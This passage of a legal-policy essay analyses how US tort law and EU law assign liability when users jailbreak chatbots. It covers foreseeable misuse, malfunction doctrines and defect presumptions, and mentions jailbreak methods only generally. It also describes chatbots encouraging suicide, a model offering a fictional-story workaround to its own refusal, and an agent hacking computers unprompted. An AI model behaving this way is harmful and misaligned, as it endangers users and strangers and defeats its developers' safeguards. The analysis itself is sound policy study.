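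The same filter might stop 60 percent of the harm in a test on last year's jailbreak prompts but only 10 percent in practice, because most of the people it blocked would reword their requests and succeed. An expert who measures a filter against a fixed list of prompts may therefore greatly overstate its value.

Each precaution's cost also has to be compared with the additional harm that precaution prevents. Suppose the developer has installed the $2 million filter that cuts the harm to $4 million, and somebody argues that it should have added a second $2 million filter to cut the harm to $3 million. The second filter would prevent only $1 million of additional harm, so its absence is not a defect, even though the two filters together would prevent $7 million of harm for $4 million.

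Without such neat figures, a real jury would have to estimate how many people a jailbreak might hurt and how much users lose when a chatbot refuses a harmless question.

### Is there a feasible alternative?

National Law Review suggests that arguments about alternative designs may not fit chatbots, because no programmer wrote the instructions that led to a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses certain words.

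This problem is less serious because the injured person doesn't have to redesign the model itself. The alternative can be a separate filter, a limit on the length of conversations or a quicker response to a reported jailbreak, all of which engineers can describe and test. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that courts in negligence cases can judge an AI developer's precautions without tracing each answer through the model, just as they decide cases about human error without understanding how the brain produced the error.

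Competitors' products are useful evidence too. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, hundreds of the jailbreaks that worked broadly on Grok 4.5 did not work broadly on two rival models, which makes it hard to argue that stronger safeguards were impossible. The comparison may be unfair if a safeguard did not exist when the developer released its model, or if the rival's system refuses more harmless questions. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further after a catastrophe and impose extra damages on a developer that left out a specific precaution used by a comparable company, if the precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

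The injured person must also prove that the alternative design would have prevented the harm. If the conversation was saved, experts can send the same prompts to the system with the proposed filter switched on. They should repeat the test many times because the system's answers vary. If the filter blocked the dangerous answer in 90 of 100 runs, it would probably have blocked it in the original conversation.

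But the test shows only what would have happened to that prompt, and the developer can argue that the user would have kept trying and found another. This argument is fairly convincing if the user had already spent hours trying different jailbreaks, but weak if a teenager found one wording that worked and had shown no sign of looking for others.

### What could a warning achieve?

A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Judge Conway found this enough for the warning claim to proceed. Many courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, since it is hard to prove what someone would have done. Ramakrishnan calls this the "heeding presumption".

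The presumption makes little sense for a user who deliberately bypasses a safeguard, and a notice that the answer may be dangerous could even reassure them that the answer is genuine. A warning is also of little use to a stranger. Joshi's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the public about ChatGPT's risks, but it is hard to see what a student walking across the campus could have done differently after reading a general notice.

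Deployers are better placed to act on a warning. If a developer tells a school's software supplier that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, the supplier can limit conversation length or choose another model. The warning should be specific enough for the supplier to respond, but publishing the exact prompts that bypass the safeguards would help attackers. The developer could send those prompts privately and publish a general description.

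The Restatement's commentary says that a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of its product should do so instead of using a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Telling users that a filter may fail would therefore not excuse a developer that could have fixed the filter cheaply.

### When the failure is itself the evidence

Sometimes a product fails so badly that nobody needs to identify the fault. If a week-old refrigerator bursts into flames in an empty kitchen, something was probably wrong with it, even if the fire destroyed the faulty part. Section 3 of the same Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect from such an accident if two conditions hold:

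1. The accident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect.
2. In this particular case, it was not *solely* the result of other causes.

Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine, and many states accept some version of it. Courts use it mostly for manufacturing defects, though it can also apply when a bad design makes a product fail much as a manufacturing defect would. It resembles an older rule in negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself.

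Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a similar rule in negligence law for the behaviour of AI models. A person who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned would not need expert testimony or other evidence that the developer was careless. The case could go to the jury, which would be free to decide either way. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. The injured person would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the harm.

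He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- The model behaves much as a human agent might, in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
- The model violates a clear or concrete safety expectation held by its user or by third parties.

His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. He thinks such behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness, because the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or released the model knowing about the risk.

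The proposal would also help people who can't find an expert witness. Many independent specialists who test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and may still own shares. They also rely on the companies' permission to test new models, so testifying against a company could hurt their careers.

One objection is that lawsuits reveal useful information because plaintiffs have to investigate how the developer behaved. If proof of a malfunction were enough, their lawyers would have less reason to look for internal emails and test results. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that the families now suing have already looked for such evidence, as the Raines did when they alleged that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests.

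### Does the user's provocation defeat the inference?

The proposal seems right for a chatbot that, unprompted, urges a distressed user towards suicide. A jailbreak is a harder case because the user has worked to make the model fail.

Under the first definition, one can ask what a human in the model's position would have understood. Suppose someone writes to a chemist in code and asks for help poisoning a neighbour. A chemist who decodes the message and helps has probably committed a crime, because they understood the request. If the same person instead convincingly claims to be a hospital toxicologist treating an urgent case, a chemist who answers may have done nothing unlawful. So answering an encoded request can be a clearer malfunction than answering a plausible lie in plain English, even though the encoded request looks more unusual.

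The definition is less helpful when the human analogy depends on state of mind. Liability for helping with a crime usually requires knowledge or intention, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model. A court could avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable person would have realised from the same conversation, but that test would cover more conduct than much of criminal law does.

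The second definition can protect strangers even if the attacker expected the safeguard to fail. People may reasonably expect a chatbot never to give step-by-step help with a mass poisoning, however someone words the request. But they can't reasonably expect that no jailbreak will ever work, because government testers found one for every system they examined up to late 2025. It is much more realistic to expect a chatbot to resist a prompt that has been on public forums for months.

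Provocation does not automatically defeat the inference under section 3 either. The second condition excludes accidents caused *solely* by something other than a defect, and a user's misconduct and a weak safeguard can both contribute to an accident. For example, a front-door lock is supposed to withstand people who try to open it without a key, so a lock that a burglar opens with a hairpin is defective even though the burglar is guilty of breaking in.

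The first condition is a bigger obstacle, because even a careful developer's safeguards sometimes fail. How much a failure reveals depends on how much more often it would happen to a careless developer than to a careful one:

odds of carelessness after the failure = odds before × P(failure if careless) ÷ P(failure if careful)

Suppose, for illustration, that a jury starts with even odds that a system was carelessly protected. A simple, well-known prompt works on 50 percent of carelessly protected systems and 1 percent of carefully protected ones. If the prompt works on the system in question, the odds of carelessness rise to 50 to 1, or about 98 percent. Now suppose instead that an expert who spends a whole day trying can bypass every carelessly protected system and 90 percent of carefully protected ones. The expert's success would raise the probability of carelessness only from 50 to about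 53 percent.

A court can therefore learn more from how much effort the user needed than from whether the user meant to provoke a failure. It should consider the number of attempts as well as the one that worked, since a single success after 1,000 refusals is different from a success on the first try. It should also check whether the system had already detected the danger. CERT/CC observed ChatGPT displaying a warning about a prompt and then answering it, a failure that the user's cleverness does little to explain.

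A sensible version of Ramakrishnan's rule would allow the inference when an easy or well-known jailbreak produces a seriously harmful answer, and require further evidence when the jailbreak is new and difficult. The developer could still rebut the inference with its test results and its record of fixing reported weaknesses.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot escape a claim by arguing that nobody at the company told the model to give the answer. This rules out the simplest legal use of the responsibility-gap argument in California.

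Under the section, the injured person must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the Raine case, OpenAI can still argue that the death had other causes and that the user evaded its safeguards, because neither argument depends on the model having acted on its own.

"The model did it by itself" is an autonomy defence and "the user tricked the model" is a misuse defence, but some arguments will be difficult to classify. For example, a developer might say that nobody could have foreseen how the model would respond to an unusual prompt. The statute allows arguments about foreseeability, but this one could easily become the forbidden autonomy defence in different words. A judge could admit evidence about what tests had shown and what reasonable testing would have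 found, but not let the company argue that nobody is responsible for an unpredictable model.

It is also uncertain how far the section affects harm from before 2026, as in the Raine case. California statutes do not normally apply to earlier events unless the legislature says so, but courts often apply new rules on how trials are conducted to any trial that starts after the rules take effect. OpenAI could argue that the section removes a defence the company had at the time, and the family could reply that the section only limits what a company may say in court.

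## How does EU law treat jailbreaks?

Two EU laws matter most when somebody gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The AI Act sets duties for companies that supply or use AI, and public authorities enforce them. The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them. Neither law uses the word "jailbreak", so lawyers have to apply more general terms.

### Misuse of a product with no fixed purpose

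Article 3(13) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose, but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a web page of the Act's definitions, describes the intended purpose as the use that the provider (the Act's term for the developer) specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

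This works well for a narrow product. If a company sells software for ranking job applications and an employer uses it to decide whom to dismiss, the employer has departed from the software's intended purpose in a way the company could have predicted. A general chatbot has no such narrow purpose. Its developer advertises it for writing, coding and answering questions, and many jailbreak prompts ask for a story, some code or an answer.

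A developer gains little by prohibiting criminal use of its chatbot in its documents. The prohibition puts criminal requests outside the intended purpose, but where the Act requires a risk assessment, the developer must still consider foreseeable misuse. Without the prohibition, the same requests arguably count as intended use, which the assessment must also cover.

The wording matters more at an earlier stage, when a system is classified. The Act's most detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. A general chatbot usually is not, but a company that adapts one to grade exams can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on those duties. The chatbot's original developer must then tell the company about known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

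### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Duty | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
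| Risk management (Article 9) and resistance to attacks (Article 15(5)) | High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| The same two duties | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
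| Safeguards against non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | All AI systems | 2 December 2026 |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It covers only risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce, and it allows some risk to remain. One successful jailbreak would not by itself put a developer in breach, but never having tested for jailbreaks might.

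Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone who types a jailbreak prompt usually has permission to use the system, so a developer could argue that this person is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The rest of Article 15(5) weakens this argument because it calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model commit a mistake, whoever sends them. Answering a request that the developer trained the model to refuse looks like such a mistake.

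The most important duties for the leading chatbots are in Article 55 and already apply. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must red-team it for systemic risks, reduce those risks, and protect its cybersecurity. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists the circumvention of safety measures among the things developers should consider when protecting the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

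Developers who sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

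Article 55 is about large-scale risks. The Code singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, though it asks developers to consider other risks too. A jailbreak that helps one person commit fraud or hurt themselves may well fall outside the article's scope. Most of the companies' reward programmes also pay little or nothing for such jailbreaks, so developers have little regulatory or commercial reason to look for them.

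### The ban on sexual images

EU legislators dealt with bypassed safeguards most directly in the new part of Article 5, which took effect eleven months after users of Grok made sexualised images of real people. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer that never intended such output still breaks the ban if both of these are true:

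- The output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and getting it does not take significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, developers should also expect foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards, and possible measures include refusal training, prompt filters and abuse detection. Output would probably not count as "reproducible" if it came from a jailbreak that worked once and that nobody can repeat, but it would if the prompt circulates on forums and works nearly every time. In that case, the developer would have to respond once someone reported it.

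The ban also applies to a business that gets around another company's safeguards to make such images. It does not apply to people who do this for personal use, because the Act does not count them as deployers, but they may be committing a crime under national law.

### Can a jailbreak be a "serious incident"?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

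Whether a jailbreak counts as a serious incident therefore depends on its consequences. If a researcher obtains instructions for a poison, there is no serious incident if nobody uses them, but there probably is if a murderer does, because the system indirectly led to the death. The developer might reply that the murderer could have found the same instructions in a library. Arguing that the model had not malfunctioned would not help, since the word "incident" is broad enough to cover the event anyway.

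Developers of models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Code, they must file the first report of a death within 10 days. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it will have little practical effect until the other high-risk rules start in December 2027.

### When the new liability rules start

The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. For that they can turn to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which left a gap of one day between the old rules and the new, until a correction in May 2026.)

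Older products stay under a directive from 1985. A model released in November 2026 could fall outside the new rules unless a later update amounts to a "substantial modification". To qualify where product safety law sets no other threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create or increase a hazard. An update that only strengthens a filter would not qualify.

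The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

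Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to sue the state for being late.

### Software is a product, but information is not

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines "product" to include software (Article 4), including AI systems and software that people use online (Recital 13). European courts will therefore not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, a question American courts still face.

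The same recital says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

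A developer could argue that a jailbroken answer is also just information. The injured person would reply that the defective product is the AI system, which failed to withhold the answer. The injured person's argument seems stronger, because recital 13 says software can cause damage "through its execution", and recital 32 refers to the expectation that developers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour.

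The injured person's case is even stronger if the complaint is about a filter. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the recitals' example of a smoke alarm, Article 7 requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This rule fits a separately sold filter well, but less so a whole chatbot, which has many other purposes.

### Is a jailbreak a "reasonably foreseeable use"?

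A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Under Recital 30, the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it does not matter that the person who wrote the jailbreak prompt wanted the safeguard to fail. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

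Two recitals describe such use, and they support different conclusions about jailbreaks. Recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A teenager who rewords a refused question could easily fall under this recital. Recital 46 limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a murder is not behaving lawfully, even if the attempt is predictable. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does not require the behaviour to be lawful.

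The word "lawful" should not defeat every claim that involves a crime, though developers will probably rely heavily on it. Recital 46 explains a rule about proof, while Article 7 contains the general test. Under Recital 55, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective even when a third party exploits it, which is often a crime. A user who only breaks the terms of use has not necessarily done anything unlawful.

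Terms of use protect developers less in the EU than in the United States. Article 15 prevents a company from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, and according to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a user ignored a warning, a court might still treat that as evidence of the user's own fault.

### How an injured person can prove a defect

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations, unless the developer proves otherwise:

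1. The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to hand over.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

The disclosure rule may prove the most useful of these. Once a claimant shows that their case is plausible, the court can order the developer to produce relevant evidence, such as red-teaming results or earlier reports of the same jailbreak. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. This is a big change in some countries. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the rule goes further than the country's existing rules.

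The rule on safety requirements will have less effect for now, because nobody can rely on Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act until they apply, and it is uncertain whether courts will treat Article 55 as a product safety requirement. Breaking a promise in the voluntary Code would not by itself trigger the rule.

Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an obvious malfunction. A chatbot that gives a child dangerous instructions after one simple rewording might qualify, but one that an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak almost certainly would not.

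Article 10(4) helps people who face "excessive difficulties" because the technology is complex. They need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court will then presume it. Suppose experts replay a saved conversation 100 times with a stronger filter, and the filter blocks the harmful answer 60 times. In a country whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, this might not prove that the lack of a stronger filter caused the harm. Under Article 10(4), it could be enough, though the developer could still try to rebut the presumption.

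### If nobody knew about the weakness

Under Article 11(1)(e), a developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. As with foreseeability, the result may depend on whether the court describes the defect as a weakness to one new prompt or to a known class of prompts.

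This defence is also difficult for an online service because the Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027, a researcher publishes a new jailbreak in March, and someone uses it to hurt a person in June. The defect is discoverable by June, while the developer still controls the chatbot. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, so the developer could argue that only knowledge in January matters. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the injured person's case.

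Article 11(1)(c) provides a separate defence for defects that probably did not exist when the product was released. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the updates were within the manufacturer's control. So a developer that left the March jailbreak unfixed could not avoid liability by showing that the chatbot was safe enough in January. This exception does not limit the defence about scientific knowledge, but the same failure to update would often weaken both defences.

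A developer that has published its model's weights can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and recital 51 excuses manufacturers when installation is beyond their control. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Countries may also depart from the knowledge defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. The same jailbreak could therefore lead to liability in Finland but not in Germany.

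### Two victims

Suppose a man jailbreaks a chatbot, gets instructions for making a poison, and poisons a colleague, who survives but suffers losses of €100,000. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. So if the chatbot's defect was also a cause, the developer would owe the colleague the full €100,000, even if a judge thought the poisoner was 95 percent to blame. The developer could try to recover money from the poisoner under national law, but it bears the risk that he cannot pay. In many American states, the colleague would bear at least part of that risk.

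The colleague must still show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the poisoning. The developer's best arguments are that its safeguards were as strong as the public could expect and that the man would have found the instructions elsewhere.

Now suppose the man jailbreaks the chatbot to get instructions for making fireworks, burns himself, and also loses €100,000. Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault. If the court found him 70 percent at fault and reduced the award to match, he would receive €30,000. It could also award him nothing, or decide that the chatbot was not defective, because the public does not expect a product to protect an adult who has worked hard to defeat its safeguards.

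The result could be very different for a child, or for a parent who rephrased an urgent medical question without meaning to get around anything. Such a parent may not have been at fault. But Article 13(2) also counts the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible, so if a child's jailbreak led to a parent's injury, the developer could try to use the child's conduct against the parent.

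Either victim may be able to claim from more than one company. If a business builds a defective model into its own chatbot and the model makes the chatbot defective, the business and the model's developer are each liable for the whole loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

### Losses the Directive does not cover

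The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work.

This excludes many of the most likely results of a jailbreak. If a fraudster uses a jailbroken chatbot to trick a pensioner into transferring €20,000, the pensioner has suffered a pure economic loss, which does not count. If someone uses one to write malware that shuts down a hospital, the hospital cannot claim for its computers, but a patient whose condition worsened because of the delay might be able to claim. A woman who finds fake sexual images of herself online has no claim for invasion of privacy alone and would need to show a medically recognised injury.

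People with these losses can still sue under national law, but they will often have to prove that the developer was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, in October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

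## How should misuse and malfunction be told apart for liability?

American and European courts can find that a user misused a chatbot and also that the chatbot was defective. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims, but only for harm that arises from user misuse. Under such a law, an injured person's whole claim against the developer could depend on whether a judge called the event misuse.

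There are at least seven plausible places to draw the line between misuse and malfunction. Each identifies something that matters, but none works on its own.

### What the user wanted, and what the user agreed to

The most natural way to tell misuse from malfunction is by the user's intent. A user's choice to hurt someone seems to matter more than anything an engineer did months earlier, and a developer can't know what each user intends. Intent is especially important in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that if a jailbroken model commits an unlawful act, the developer did not intend it, because the model was acting outside the developer's safety instructions, but the developer may still have been negligent.

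If a novelist and a poisoner send a chatbot the same jailbreak prompt and receive the same recipe, only the poisoner is a criminal. But the safeguard performed identically in both conversations, so it malfunctioned either in both or in neither.

Breach of the terms of use is easier to prove because the rules were written before the harm and nobody has to guess what the user was thinking. But the developer writes those rules. It could forbid users to "obtain harmful output by any means", which would make every failure of its safeguards count as misuse. If the law also protected developers from misuse claims, a developer could use its terms to exempt itself from liability for those failures.

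### What the developer promised

A court could instead compare the model's answer with the developer's published description of how the model should behave. The advantage of this test is that it looks only at the product, so the court would not need to know anything about the user.

If malfunction means departing from the stated design, a chatbot whose maker promises nothing and installs no safeguards never malfunctions when it helps with weapons. If another company promises that its chatbot will refuse all such requests and it refuses 99 percent of them, that chatbot malfunctions on the other 1 percent, although the one without safeguards is far more dangerous.

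### How hard the bypass was, and how much it helped

A safeguard that anyone can get past in a minute is probably a poor one. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls such safeguards "brittle" and argues that they reflect an unreasonable design choice when sturdier ones were feasible. It also treats a failure to red-team for jailbreaks as strong evidence of carelessness. Effort is also a useful criterion because testers can measure it, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it timed its experts.

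Effort is a difficult test to apply because it varies from person to person. An expert may need six weeks to discover a jailbreak that someone else can paste in seconds. A user's great effort can even count against the developer. If one account sends 3,000 versions of a refused question about nerve gas, the user has worked hard, but the developer has also had 3,000 chances to notice.

Another approach is to measure how much the answer added to what the user could already do:

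added risk = P(harm with the answer) − P(harm without it)

If a would-be poisoner had a 30 percent chance of success with the chatbot's answer and 29 percent with a library book, the answer added one percentage point. It seems unfair to make a company pay for harm that would almost certainly have happened anyway. Google used similar reasoning when it excluded from its bounty harmful uses that were already possible with other tools.

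Small additions can still matter when many people receive them. If each of 1,000 would-be poisoners becomes one percentage point more likely to succeed, there will be ten more successful poisonings on average. The measure also works badly for a distressed person who already knows the facts and is harmed by hours of encouragement. And it mostly concerns causation, whereas a filter that lets through a useless recipe has failed even if nobody is worse off.

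### What somebody could have done about it

The best way to decide whether the developer was at fault is to ask whether a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the harm, because this focuses on a choice the developer had. The safeguard might be a filter, a limit on long conversations, or a rule for suspending accounts.

However, a product can malfunction without its developer being at fault. If a chatbot tells a ten-year-old who wants a fun experiment to do something very dangerous, most people would call this a malfunction, even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution.

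If no safeguard would have worked, perhaps the developer should not have released the model. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, thinks negligence law cannot deal with such a case, because courts look for a precaution the developer failed to take, and here there was none. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball in the road, in which Lord Reid wrote that people should not play on a ground at all if they cannot do so without substantial risk. On this view, withholding a model, or some of its abilities, is a precaution a court can consider.

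The last candidate comes from economics. The law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the version in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972), the court looks for the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court does not have to weigh these costs itself, whereas it would under Learned Hand's formula.

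For jailbreaks, the developer will often be the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, because one filter protects everybody. If a filter costs $500,000, and a million possible victims would each have to spend $5 to protect themselves, the developer can prevent the harm for a tenth of the price.

If liability falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a poisoner is liable for a poisoning because he could simply have chosen not to do it. That is no help if he has no money and the threat of prison has not deterred him. In other cases, the cheapest avoider is the victim. If a hospital could have blocked malware made with a jailbreak by installing a free update, this test might leave the hospital with the loss. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a household that might have to move away from a polluting factory, and accepts that such results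 can offend people's sense of who is at fault.

### Five cases

These tests give different answers when applied to the same events:

- **The expert** spends weeks getting past a model's safeguards and uses the answer to injure a stranger.
- **The novice** also wants to injure a stranger, and pastes in a widely known jailbreak that the developer never fixed.
- **The distressed user** talks to a chatbot for many hours and drifts past its safeguards without meaning to.
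- **The prompted user** asks for something harmful in plain words. The model refuses, but adds that it could answer if this were for a story. The user says that it is, gets the answer, and hurts someone.
- **The agent**, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into another company's computers although nobody gave it a hostile prompt.

The table shows the answer each test seems to support. The bottom row shows who should pay, because Calabresi's test does not depend on whether a jailbreak is labelled misuse or malfunction.

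| Dividing line | Expert | Novice | Distressed user | Prompted user | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent | Misuse | Misuse | Malfunction | Misuse | Malfunction |
| Breach of terms | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, on paper | Misuse | No user to blame |
| Departure from stated design | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Effort and skill | Misuse | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | No bypass by a user |
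| What the answer added | Unclear | Malfunction, if a lot | Unclear | Unclear | No answer to measure |
| Reasonable safeguard | Usually misuse | Malfunction | Probably malfunction | Malfunction | Depends on the facts |
| Cheapest avoider | Unclear | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The tests based on intent and breach of terms give the same result for the expert and the novice, although one developer had strong safeguards and the other ignored a known problem. The test based on departure from the stated design gives the same result in every column, so it can't distinguish between the cases. The tests based on effort and reasonable safeguards do better, but they classify the novice's case as a malfunction and so leave out the novice's intent to hurt someone.

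### Two questions instead of one

The tests conflict because the same jailbreak can involve both misuse and malfunction. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to learn how to make a poison misuses the model's knowledge of chemistry. The safeguard is a different part of the system, and the developer built it to stop this kind of misuse, so the user's misconduct does not explain why the safeguard failed.

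General Motors made a similar argument about crashes in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), claiming that it had no duty to design a car for collisions because nobody buys a car to crash it. A federal appeals court disagreed, because collisions are foreseeable and a bad design can make the injuries worse. A drunk driver can therefore be to blame for a crash while the manufacturer is to blame for a steering column that caused a broken neck instead of a bruise. States disagree about whether the driver's fault should then reduce the driver's own damages. The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect because few drivers crash on purpose, but a jailbreak filter is meant to resist deliberate attacks.

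An article in Lawfare observes that users' behaviour often contributes to the harm AI causes, but that similar behaviour has not stopped some courts from allowing product claims against social media platforms. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) separates two considerations in current tort law, how much control the user had over the output and how far the developer could foresee the product's uses and harms. A user can have a lot of control over an output that the developer should have foreseen.

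A court could ask whether the user behaved wrongly and, separately, whether the safeguard failed against something it should have withstood. The user's intent is relevant to the first question, while the effort the jailbreak took, its age and the available alternatives are evidence on the second.

The expert clearly misused the model. A safeguard that withstands a specialist's attacks for weeks is probably as strong as anyone could expect, so the developer should not normally be liable. That could change if the expert used one account throughout and the developer ignored repeated alarms.

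When a novice uses a well-known jailbreak to try to hurt someone, the novice's intent makes it misuse, and the developer's failure to fix the jailbreak makes it a malfunction too. The developer's share of the blame would depend on how long it had known about the jailbreak and how difficult it was to fix.

The distressed user has not misused the product in a blameworthy way, even if the conversation broke the terms of use. The safeguard failed in the situation it was needed for. OpenAI says the Raine case is different because Raine deliberately got around the safeguards.

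The user is responsible for the injury, but the developer would have little basis for complaining about a workaround that its own model suggested. Similarly, a shop assistant has not really refused to sell alcohol to a teenager if they then mention which date of birth the till will accept. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts look at who controlled the means, who relied on whose expertise, and when someone departed from the shared undertaking. The main evidence would be the log of the interaction, which in this case would show whether the user or the model first mentioned a story. If the user had been an unhappy teenager, as the Raines allege their son was, rather than someone planning an attack, little of the user's conduct would count as misuse.

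### An agent with no hostile prompt

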